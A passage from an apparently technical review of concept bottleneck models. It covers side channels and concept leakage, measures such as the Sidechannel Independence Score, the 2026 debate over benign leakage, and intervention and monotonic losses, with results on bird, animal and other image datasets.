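The unrestricted channel encodes the whole class, since accuracy barely falls when the model is given a wrong category. The penalty moves the channel much closer to the ideal. It doesn't lower accuracy before corrections, and it raises accuracy after them by 11 points. The penalized model's 8% accuracy with a "wrong" category overstates the remaining duplication. That category comes from a randomly chosen image and is right one time in 20, so a perfectly complementary channel with the same corrected accuracy would score about 4%.

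The penalty didn't help when the concepts were poor. Another test used the original annotations of individual bird photographs, without the species-level majority vote. A model with no side channel reached 47% accuracy with predicted concepts and only 37% with the annotated ones, almost exactly the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues found for the best classifier on such annotations. An unrestricted channel raised accuracy to 76%, and replacing the concepts with another bird's lowered it only to 74%, so a user could read and correct the 112 named attributes with almost no effect on the prediction. The mutual information penalty reduced accuracy to 73% before corrections and 75% after them, two points below the unrestricted channel.

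Zabounidis and colleagues also conclude that the estimated mutual information between concepts and channel predicts how well a model responds to corrections better than correlation does, except in very small channels. Their figures support this for CIFAR-100 and mostly for the knee data, but on the bird data correlation was the better predictor for five of the seven channel sizes. Neither estimate is reliable enough to replace testing a model by setting its concepts to wrong values.

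### Comparing predictions with the channel on and off

A side channel can complement the concepts perfectly and still determine most predictions. Debot and Marra therefore measure how much a model relies on its channel, whatever the channel contains. They distinguish two properties that people often combine under the word "interpretable":

- A model has *functional interpretability* if a person can follow how it computes the label from its concepts and channel, for example through a linear layer or a short logical rule.
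- A prediction has *representation interpretability* if the values it depends on all have a meaning that people understand. Debot and Marra count only the named concepts as such values.

A model's computation can be easy to follow even when the values it uses have no known meaning. Suppose a linear layer gives zero weight to every concept and copies the label from one unnamed neuron. The computation is simple, but the explanation is useless because nobody knows how the neuron got its value. The reverse is true of a large neural network that reads only named concepts, since its inputs are meaningful but its computation is hard to follow.

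To switch the channel off, Debot and Marra replace its image-dependent distribution $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every image:

$$p_{\text{off}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z)\, p(y \mid c, z).$$

The fixed distribution can be the channel's average over the training images, or the model can learn it. Havasi and colleagues' method instead infers the channel values from the concepts with a small neural network. Debot and Marra object that this network would come between the concepts and the label, so even a linear label predictor would no longer be easy to follow.

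Their *Sidechannel Independence Score*, or SIS, is the share of inputs for which the predicted label is the same with the channel on and off:

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{on}}(x) = \hat{y}_{\text{off}}(x)]\big].$$

A score of 100% means that removing the channel never changes the predicted label. This score is easier to explain to a user than a number of bits, but it depends on how common each label is. Suppose 90% of the animals are dogs, and a species bit lets the model classify every animal correctly. Fur and tail don't distinguish the species, so with the bit off the model always predicts "dog". The two sets of predictions agree 90% of the time, even though the concepts contribute nothing. A reported score should come with the score that a constant prediction would get.

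Debot and Marra also understate the uncertainty in the score. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over $n$ independent cases is likely to be from the true value:

$$P\big(|\widehat{\text{SIS}} - \text{SIS}| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 cases. But setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000} \approx 0.043$, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of ±2 points would require about 4,600 cases.

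### Training a model to rely less on its channel

The score can't serve directly as a training loss, because a small change in the model usually leaves every predicted label as it was. Debot and Marra instead penalise the difference between the label probabilities with the channel on and off. For each training example, the model maximises

$$\log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha \log p(c \mid x) - \beta\, \text{DIV}\big(p_{\text{on}}(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_{\text{off}}(y \mid c, x)\big),$$

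where DIV is any measure of the difference between two distributions. The weight $\beta$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for independence from the channel. The model can reduce the penalty by using the channel less, or by learning to predict the label better from the concepts alone.

They tested the penalty on two datasets. In CelebA, the labels are whether a celebrity is male, young and attractive. The concepts are the other facial attributes, which are not enough to predict the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, which determine the sum. The next table shows how each of the five designs they compared did on MNIST-Addition when trained with the penalty.

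| Design | What the side channel provides | Label predictor | Digit sums with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector | Neural network | Accurate without the channel |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Neural network | Accurate without the channel |
| Linear residual model | A vector | Linear layer | Accurate or independent, not both |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A logical rule for each input | Applies the rule to the concepts | Accurate or independent, not both |
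| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice among learned rules | Applies the chosen rule | Accurate or independent, not both |

Without the penalty, the most accurate models all had low independence scores, even the models with neural label predictors on the digit sums, which did not need a channel. Part of the gap may come from how Debot and Marra switched off the channel. For models trained without the penalty, they replaced a vector channel with the average of its training vectors, while models trained with the penalty learned a replacement. The average vector may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training, and that alone could change its output.

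On CelebA, more independence generally meant lower accuracy, as expected when concepts are missing. But the drop could be small. The most accurate linear residual model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the penalised model, the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to concepts such as grey hair rather than to unnamed variables. The weights are weaker evidence than the score, because a channel variable with large values can have a strong effect through a small weight.

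The penalty also made models respond better to corrections, and it raised independence more than two existing methods for encouraging the use of concepts. The first, which switches the channel off at random during training, improved the independence score only to the extent that accuracy didn't suffer. The second, adapted from Shang and colleagues, trains the concept-based prediction separately from the channel and improved the score only slightly.

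### When a model needs the channel although no concept is missing

A low independence score doesn't prove that the concept set is incomplete, as the digit sums show. Debot and Marra explain why with the XOR task, in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present.

A linear label predictor gives each combination of concepts a score $s(c_1, c_2) = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b$ and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Whatever the weights are,

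$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the predictor gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. When all four are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%.

With two channel variables, one for each way of having exactly one concept, the model is always right. Without the channel, the model is a linear function of the concepts, so its predictions with and without the channel can agree on at most three of the four concept combinations. A perfectly accurate model of this kind therefore can't have an independence score above 75%, even though the concepts fully determine the label.

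A linear model has the same difficulty with digit sums. If its score for "the sum is 7" is high for the digit pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3), it must also be high for (3, 3) or (4, 4). The linear model needs the side channel to avoid this, but a neural network can learn the sums from the digits.

The Concept Memory Reasoner should also have worked without the channel, because it applies all its learned rules together when the channel is off, but in practice it didn't learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees trained on the true concepts, it came close to perfect accuracy and perfect independence from the channel. This suggests that a model can sometimes combine meaningful inputs, a readable rule and high accuracy, if someone finds the right rules.

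If a model has a low score, its designer therefore needs to know whether the cause is the concepts or the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score helps distinguish the two, because it would be 1 for the XOR model. If completeness is high and independence is low, a more flexible label predictor may solve the problem without new annotations. Adding one concept, "both are present", would also let a linear layer compute XOR.

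The example also shows a drawback of forcing the channel to be independent of the concepts. The two channel variables contain only information about the two concepts, so a strong mutual information penalty would remove them and accuracy would fall to 75%. Debot and Marra argue more generally that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction that depends only on concepts, since a model can ignore a channel that duplicates the concepts, and a channel with entirely different information can still decide the label.

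### What a high independence score can hide

Suppose the only concept is "retractable claws", which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a side channel has the same values. The model adds the claws value to twice the channel value and predicts "cat" if the total is positive. The totals are 3 for cats and −3 for dogs with the channel on, and 1 and −1 with the channel fixed at its average of 0. Every predicted label stays the same, so the independence score is 100%.

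Yet the channel decides the label whenever it disagrees with the concept. If the model gets both wrong for a photograph of a cat, the total is −3. A user who corrects the claws raises it only to −1, so the prediction is still "dog". Setting the concepts to wrong values would expose the problem, because accuracy would stay at 100%. The training penalty would also detect a difference, since it compares probabilities, and totals of 3 and 1 give different probabilities. Debot and Marra describe better responses to corrections as an automatic benefit of relying less on the channel, but this example shows that a high score alone doesn't guarantee that benefit.

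The score is also reliable only if the concepts match their names. The leaky soft model of cats and dogs has no side channel to switch off, so its independence score would be 100%. Debot and Marra reduce the risk of leakage by rounding the concepts and by keeping the label loss from reaching the concept predictor. But their label predictor trains on predicted concepts, so it could still learn from mistakes that depend on the label, such as failing to detect a tail more often on cats than on dogs. In a jointly trained soft model, penalising the side channel might push label information back into the concept scores, which would raise the independence score while making the model less honest.

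These tests give a declared channel an advantage over leakage in soft scores. Rounding the scores and recomputing the label removes both the leaked information and the model's legitimate uncertainty about the concepts, so a change in the label wouldn't show which had mattered. The advantage over embedding models is smaller, because Debot and Marra treat the embedding vectors as a side channel, which can also be turned off by replacing them with fixed vectors. A separate question is whether extra information needs to be removed if corrections still work, and Zarlenga argues that it doesn't.

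Measuring a side channel well does not identify the information it carries. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the channel's covariance with the concepts could help identify it. They plotted these covariances for two animal photographs and found different patterns, but left the interpretation to future work.

### Do people notice that an explanation is partial?

These measurements don't help a person who sees only the concept list. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether users of a concept model notice when its display omits a side channel. Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that many would not.

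The most relevant evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), which studied explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. It interviewed nine people about three common kinds of explanation, including one that ranks the factors behind a decision and one that plots how the score would change if a single factor changed. The participants generally understood what an explanation stated, but when they needed something it didn't contain, they often filled the gap with a plausible assumption without realising it. For example, some treated the shape of a plotted curve as evidence of how important the factor was.

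Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, didn't reliably correct these misreadings. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation can't support a conclusion and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. (The paper calls such explanations "leaky", but it means that a correct reading depends on hidden details, not that concepts contain extra information.)

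An omission can also make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then produced an explanation that closely matched the rules' decisions but cited factors such as prior jail time and mentioned neither race nor gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when shown this explanation instead of the actual rules. The researchers designed the explanation to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary omissions have this effect. But a list of concepts could mislead in the same way if race or gender reached the label through an undisclosed channel.

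Studies of concept models give less direct evidence. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested models without a side channel on 705 people, who classified either suspicious emails or sparrows. Participants who could change the concepts changed only 22% of the wrongly detected ones for emails and 33% for birds. More than a third of these participants never changed any. If people leave most visible errors uncorrected, they probably won't do better with information that isn't on the screen.

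Seeing the concepts helped participants resist the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, those who saw the predicted label and the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. A side channel could undermine this benefit, because if the channel causes the mistake, every displayed concept may be correct, and a user who checks them all will find no reason to doubt the prediction.

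*Bridging the Gap* (2020) asked people whether concept-based explanations of a planning system were complete. The average ratings were 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 in two tests with about 20 people each. The study did not compare fuller explanations with less complete ones, so these ratings don't show whether people can tell when something is missing, though the middling scores may indicate some awareness of gaps.

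Deliberately giving people only part of an explanation can make them less likely to overrely on a system's suggestions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports this effect in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, on finding shortest paths and correcting text. That kind of omission gives people a reason to think for themselves, but they have less reason to keep checking when a concept list looks complete.

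Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a concept model should state what its concept list leaves out and also compare its full prediction with the one based on the listed concepts alone. For the cats and dogs model, the screen could show "cat, 100%" for the full prediction and "cat, 50%" for the one based only on fur and tail. The user would then know that the displayed concepts give no reason to predict cat over dog.

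## The 2026 dispute over whether leakage can be harmless

Most of the designs so far treat leakage as a fault and try to remove it, or at least move it out of the named concepts. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the main papers on concept embeddings, disagreed in a July 2026 position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Zarlenga argues that a model with incomplete concepts needs some leakage, and that the right kind of leakage does not interfere with corrections.

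In October, Zarlenga, a defender of leakage, and Christopher Banerji, a critic of it, co-authored a reply showing that the proposed conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. Banerji had co-written *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which describes leakage as models exploiting unintended information.

### Why a model might need leakage

Zarlenga starts from the problem of incomplete concept sets, which no label predictor can make up for on its own. Machine-generated sets don't solve it, because models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Zarlenga also cites surveys in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability. Designers must therefore either accept an inaccurate model or let information from the image reach the label predictor by some other route.

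Part of the disagreement is about how to define leakage. Zarlenga counts every such route as leakage, including a declared side channel. By this definition, the side channel that Havasi and colleagues built to address leakage is itself leaky, though many people who object to leaky concept scores would not object to that channel.

The conference slides for *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) list three common complaints about leakage: it makes corrections ineffective, makes models less interpretable, and can lead to shortcuts or violations of privacy and fairness. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes only the first two. The paper accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, including the problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found with corrections on unfamiliar images, but does not address them.

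### Sufficiency and localisation

Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ has two parts. A correction changes the concept part $\bar{C}_i$ and leaves the residual part $R_i$ alone. In a model with a declared side channel, the channel is the residual part, and all the concepts share it. Writing $R$ for all the residual parts together, and $-i$ for every concept except $i$, the conditions are:

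- *Sufficiency*: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The residual parts contain all the label information that the image has and the true concepts lack.
- *Localisation*: $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The concept part adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The soft model of cats and dogs fails the sufficiency condition. A correction overwrites the entire fur score, so the model has no residual part, and the missing bit about the species disappears. A model with a separate species bit and the embedding model whose vectors stored the species in their second number both meet both conditions.

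Zarlenga points out that the conditions describe only what the label predictor receives, not how it uses that input. A hybrid model could meet both conditions and still ignore every correction.

The conditions also permit more duplication than their names suggest. Suppose the concepts "retractable claws" and "slit pupils" are both true of every cat and no dog. Once one is known, the other adds nothing, so the right-hand side of the localisation condition is zero for both. A side channel that contains the species makes the left-hand side zero as well. It also meets the sufficiency condition, since the concepts lack no information. The channel therefore counts as benign under the definition, although it makes both concepts unnecessary. The 112 bird concepts overlap similarly, because a species can usually be identified without any one of them.

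### A loss computed after every correction

To encourage benign leakage, Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint training loss. This *intervention loss* is the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the model's representation of the image after those corrections, and $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ is the term's weight. The term requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

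A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. After a full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts $C$ and the residual $R$. The lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label, which is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which depends only on the data. It can therefore lower the loss only by raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, the quantity in the sufficiency condition. That quantity can't exceed $I(Y; X \mid C)$, because the model computes the residual from the image. The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the true label probabilities, but the linear predictors in Zarlenga's experiments may not be able to.

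The proof doesn't cover localisation, so Zarlenga relies there on a hypothesis about *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions when more complex ones would also work. When the true concepts are already in the label predictor's input, using them directly should be simpler than recovering the same information from the image and storing it elsewhere.

One experiment gives this some support. Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on bird species without any concept loss, but with an intervention loss that overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values. Correcting those neurons later raised the network's accuracy. The neurons' own outputs also matched their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, even though no term in the loss rewarded this. However, the network still received the concept annotations through the values written into its neurons.

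### What the loss explains about earlier designs

Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of the intervention loss when its weight goes to infinity. In a plain soft model, correcting every concept replaces the whole bottleneck, so the intervention loss becomes $L_Y(f(c), y)$, the same loss that independent training uses for the label predictor.

The equivalence doesn't extend to the concept predictor. Overwriting its outputs cuts it off from the intervention loss, so increasing that loss's weight has no direct effect on it. The ordinary label loss, if kept, can still push label information into the concept scores. This may explain a result on AwA2, the animal photograph dataset, with only nine concepts. Jointly trained soft models with the intervention loss were more accurate than independent ones before corrections, but became less accurate as concepts were corrected, probably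 because their scores still contained leaked label information that the corrections erased.

The loss also helps explain why some models with side channels respond to corrections and others don't. The large hybrid model in the concept embedding paper trained on predicted concepts and barely responded to corrections. Havasi and colleagues trained their label predictor on true concepts together with the side channel, which amounts to using the intervention loss, and their model responded well. Random interventions in concept embedding models have a similar effect because they give the label predictor some true concepts in every training example.

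The intervention loss doesn't stop a channel from duplicating the concepts, because a channel that contains the whole label reaches the same minimum loss as one that contains only the information missing from the concepts. In Zabounidis and colleagues' bird model, an unrestricted channel duplicated the concepts even though the label predictor had trained on true concepts, so simplicity bias evidently did not prevent duplication there.

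### The test with 22 bird concepts

Zarlenga's main experiment keeps seven of the 28 groups of bird attributes, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. Without the intervention loss, three kinds of leaky model did not improve or got worse when concepts were corrected: joint models that pass on raw scores, hybrids with 500 unnamed units, and embedding models trained without random interventions. With the loss, all three improved as more concepts were corrected.

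The hybrid's results are the most striking, because its unnamed units outnumber its concepts by more than twenty to one. Before any corrections, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained soft model. It predicted concepts about as well as that model, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was after all 22 concepts had been corrected, so it must have combined the true concepts with other information from the photograph.

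Unannotated concepts probably explain only part of the 26-point gap, because a side channel can also make up for concepts that the model predicts wrongly. The results of Marcou and colleagues suggested that such mistakes cause most of the errors with 22 bird concepts.

Zarlenga also ran the comparison with all 112 concepts. The models that had ignored corrections responded to them without the intervention loss, except the embedding model without random interventions, which improved very little. This supports the view that incompleteness is a large part of the problem.

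The loss also made hybrids and embedding models respond strongly to corrections on four other tasks: the birds with all 312 attributes, CIFAR-10 with 143 machine-labelled concepts, the animals with nine concepts, and SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes. SUN has only about 20 images per class, so a large side channel can easily memorise them. For that dataset, Zarlenga also tested a version that switched off a random 75% of the unnamed units during training.

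### Do similar weights mean similar reasoning?

Critics of leakage also say that it makes a model harder to interpret. In reply, Zarlenga compared the label predictors of the hybrid and independent models. Both are linear, so each species has one weight for every input. For each species, Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models.

| Models compared | Average overlap, out of 5 |
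|---|---|
| Two independent models with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with the intervention loss, and an independent model | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without the intervention loss, and an independent model | 2.01 |

The hybrid had 522 inputs, so five chosen at random would share about 0.05 inputs, on average, with the independent model's list. The pattern also held for lists of other lengths. This result is good evidence that the intervention loss makes the hybrid give its named concepts much the same relative importance as an independent model does.

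But the comparison leaves out the combined weight of the 500 unnamed units. Suppose that, for some species, five concepts have a weight of 1 and every unnamed unit has a weight of 0.1. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, so the overlap can be perfect. If every input rises by one, however, the five concepts add 5 to the species' score and the unnamed units add 50. Even if the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, so that many of their effects cancel, the unnamed units together move the score as much as the five concepts do ($\sqrt{500} \times 0.1 = \sqrt{5} \times 1 \approx 2.24$).

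The weights also don't account for the size of the inputs. A concept lies between 0 and 1, but the unnamed units can fall outside that range, so a unit with a small weight can still have a large effect. Zarlenga's argument doesn't use two tests that would help. Debot and Marra's independence score, which compares predictions with the channel on and off, would measure the channel's influence more directly. Giving the hybrid wrong concepts would show whether its channel duplicates them.

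Zarlenga adds that partial explanations are still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This is true if the aim is to explain why a bird belongs to a species, but less convincing if the aim is to explain what the model did. A hard, independently trained model's prediction depends only on its listed concepts, even if they are a poor guide to the species, while the hybrid's prediction also depends on 500 values that nobody can interpret.

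### Corrections that make a prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) replied in October with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Their argument starts from the fact that the intervention loss measures only what happens after someone has corrected every concept. But a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a user will usually check only a few.

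For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, let $\mathcal{R}_S$ be the average label loss after those corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the average loss before any. The *intervention harm* of correcting $S$ is

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing.$$

A positive value means that true corrections made the predictions worse on average. *Endpoint harm* is the value after all concepts have been corrected, and *partial harm* is the value after only some have. The side channel stays fixed throughout. Verghese and colleagues note that endpoint harm is a kind of partial harm when the concept set is incomplete, because a user who corrects every named concept still hasn't supplied the missing ones.

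### A model that meets the conditions and still fails

Their main theorem is that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, while corrections raise its loss by an arbitrarily large amount. They prove this by constructing such a model, and illustrate it with an example about cats and dogs.

Suppose an animal's label is a score, with 1 point for having fur and 10 points for being a cat. Half the animals have fur and half are cats, and the two are unrelated. Fur is the only named concept, and the model gets it wrong for 1% of animals. The side channel is a single bit, which is 1 if the animal is either predicted to have fur or is a cat, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor compares this bit with the fur prediction to work out whether the animal is a cat.

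This works until someone corrects a mistake. Take a furry cat, whose true label is 11, and suppose the model has missed the fur:

| | Fur | Channel | Species inferred | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | Cat | 10 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | Dog | 1 |

The correction fixes the fur value, but the channel's bit was meaningful only in combination with the old value, so the label predictor now infers the wrong species. The error grows from 1 to 10. Averaged over all animals, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

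The model nevertheless comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone who knows the true fur value can infer the species from the channel 99% of the time, so the channel supplies 0.92 of the one missing bit. Localisation holds exactly, because it compares amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. Given the channel, the predicted fur value adds the right amount of information about the label, one bit, but that bit reveals the species.

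A better label predictor would not solve the problem. Retraining it on the true fur values without changing the channel would still leave a squared error of 0.99 after corrections. This undermines Zarlenga's claim that benign leakage at least allows a suitable label predictor to be accurate and respond well to corrections.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. The harm can grow without limit only because the label's scale can. If $p$ is the error rate for fur and $b$ is the number of points for a cat, the harm divided by the variance of the label is $4p(b^2-1)/(b^2+1)$. This ratio is always below $4p$, so it shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rare and the sufficiency condition comes closer to holding. In the example, the ratio is about 4%.

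The theorem also does not show that minimising the intervention loss would produce such a model. The image reveals the species, so a channel that simply recorded the species would leave no error after the fur was corrected, and the loss would reward it. Experiments are needed to test whether the loss prevents harm in practice, particularly under partial corrections, which the loss does not cover.

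### A penalty for each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues propose a *monotonic loss* that penalises a model whenever correcting one more concept makes the label prediction worse. If $\ell_S$ is the label loss for one image after the concepts in $S$ have been corrected, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

With 50 concepts there are far too many possible steps to check, so training samples five for each batch of images. For each step, it puts the concepts in a random order, picks how many have already been corrected, and compares the loss before and after correcting the next one. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

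They first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data, with five named concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones. Five concepts can be corrected in 120 different orders, so they could check them all. Without either new loss, 84% of the orders raised the average loss above its starting value at some point. The intervention loss removed the average endpoint harm but left some partial harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Models whose labels depended more on the hidden concepts had more endpoint harm and more harmful orders, but their largest partial harm was no greater.

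The bird experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, the team trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed units on top of a frozen CLIP image network, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders:

- With neither new loss, correcting every concept raised the average label loss by 0.0198.
- With the intervention loss, correcting every concept lowered the label loss by 0.0019, so the average endpoint harm was gone. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054.
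- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0004.

Species accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. The concept predictions were slightly less accurate with the new losses than without them.

### How much harm is that?

The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rise in average loss above 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 is roughly equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 50% to 49.7%. With the monotonic loss, the probability would fall to 49.98%. Even the endpoint harm of the model with neither loss would lower it only to 49%.

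The percentage also doesn't measure how often a user would get a worse answer. Each state is an average over 2,374 test images, all with the same concepts corrected, so a state that counts as harmless may still include many predictions that got worse.

The benefits of correction are just as small. Correcting all 50 concepts improves the model with the intervention loss by 0.0019, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.1%. In Zarlenga's test, by contrast, corrections raised accuracy steeply.

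The annotations may explain much of this difference. Zarlenga used the species-level concept lists, in which every true value helps identify the species. Verghese and colleagues used the original annotations of individual photographs, which are far less useful for identifying the species and contain more mistakes. Zabounidis and colleagues had found that a model with an unrestricted channel barely used such annotations. The difference in the weight of the intervention loss, which was 1 in the October experiment and 5 in Zarlenga's hybrid, may also have contributed.

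### Less harm without better predictions

Harm is the loss after a correction minus the loss before it, so it can fall without any corrected prediction getting better. If a correction raises one model's loss from 0.70 to 0.71 and leaves another's at 0.72, the second model shows no harm, even though its loss is higher both before and after the correction. A model that ignores corrections also shows no harm.

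Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, tested whether either explanation applied to the monotonic loss. They repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly generated concept sets and again found less partial harm in every set. But the label loss was higher in every set, whether they corrected none, some or all of the concepts. The increase was about 0.011 in the models as trained, and 0.005 after a standard adjustment to their confidence. The largest partial harm fell by only about 0.004.

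In the unadjusted models, the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by 0.0042, but only because it raised the starting loss by 0.0111 and the loss after the corrections by 0.0069. Predictions were therefore worse at both points. The original comparison had not revealed this problem because accuracy hardly changed.

In another test, Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions and trained only the model's response to corrections. The monotonic loss cut the harm from single corrections to 8.5% of its level without the loss, but it also cut the benefit to 9.3%, so the model had mostly learned to respond less.

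A much simpler change had a similar effect in the jointly trained models. Lai and colleagues multiplied the response to each correction by a constant, typically about 0.13, in models trained with the intervention loss alone. The largest partial harm then matched that of the models with the monotonic loss, and the label loss was lower. However, the models with the monotonic loss still had fewer orders with a harmful state, 45% compared with 61%.

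The way the penalty is calculated may explain the lost benefit. It applies to each image separately, so if a correction improves nine predictions and worsens one, the improvements don't offset the penalty. In models trained without the monotonic loss, 40% of the penalty would have fallen on steps that lowered the average label loss.

These increases in label loss are also small. In the test with fixed starting predictions, the label loss before corrections was 0.739, so an increase of 0.005 is less than 1%. The results also depend on the weight given to the monotonic loss, which Verghese and colleagues set to 100. At weights of 1 and 3, Lai and colleagues got 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm without raising the label loss after partial corrections.

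They found the same pattern with a different training method on breast ultrasound images, where the concepts describe features of a lesion and the label is whether it is malignant. The method trains a model on the worst result that any set of corrections could produce, instead of the average. When both models started from the same predictions, the worst-case method reduced benefit more than harm in all 21 comparisons. On one set of images, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. The models predicted the concepts poorly, so these results may not hold for models that predict them better.

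### Updating the side channel after a correction

Verghese and colleagues suspect that partial corrections do harm because they create combinations of concept and channel values that were rare in the label predictor's training. The monotonic loss trains the model to handle those combinations. The Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models of Marcou and colleagues, also from October 2026, are designed to avoid such combinations by changing the channel when a concept changes, using the same formula that updates related concepts.

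This could, in principle, repair the model in the theorem. For a cat, the channel should be 1 if the model predicts no fur and 0 if it predicts fur, so the channel and the fur prediction have a negative covariance. For a dog, the two should be equal, so the covariance is positive. The model predicts a separate covariance for each image, so it could represent both cases and flip the channel's bit when a user corrects the fur prediction.

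Marcou and colleagues adapted the intervention loss to this design by setting all concepts to their true values, updating the channel to match, and then computing the label loss. The next table compares the design's label accuracy before corrections with that of three others. The embedding model was trained with random interventions instead of the intervention loss.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
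|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic, no intervention loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic, with intervention loss | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

Concept embeddings also recover most of the accuracy lost to missing concepts. They differ clearly from the residual model only on the reduced bird set, where the residual model leads by 3.4 points. That lead disappears without the intervention loss, so it probably comes from the loss rather than from how the channel works. All the models predict concepts about equally well, with average AUCs within a percentage point of each other on every dataset.

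The designs differ more once users start correcting concepts. On the reduced bird set, the residual model beat the embedding model after a few corrections, when an advantage matters most to users. With every concept corrected, the residual model came close to the embedding model. On both bird sets, corrections also improved the residual model's predictions of the remaining concepts, raising its average concept AUC above the embedding model's.

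The results on the animal photographs were less encouraging. On both the full and the reduced set, the first few corrections made the residual model's concept predictions slightly worse, as in the stochastic model. With all 85 concepts corrected, its label accuracy was still below the 100% that a linear classifier reaches with the same true values. Those 85 concepts alone determine the animal, so the channel could add nothing useful and may have caused the remaining errors.

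Marcou and colleagues report accuracy averaged over random corrections, not the change in label loss for each set of corrected concepts, so it is still unknown whether updating the channel reduces the partial harm that Verghese and colleagues measured.
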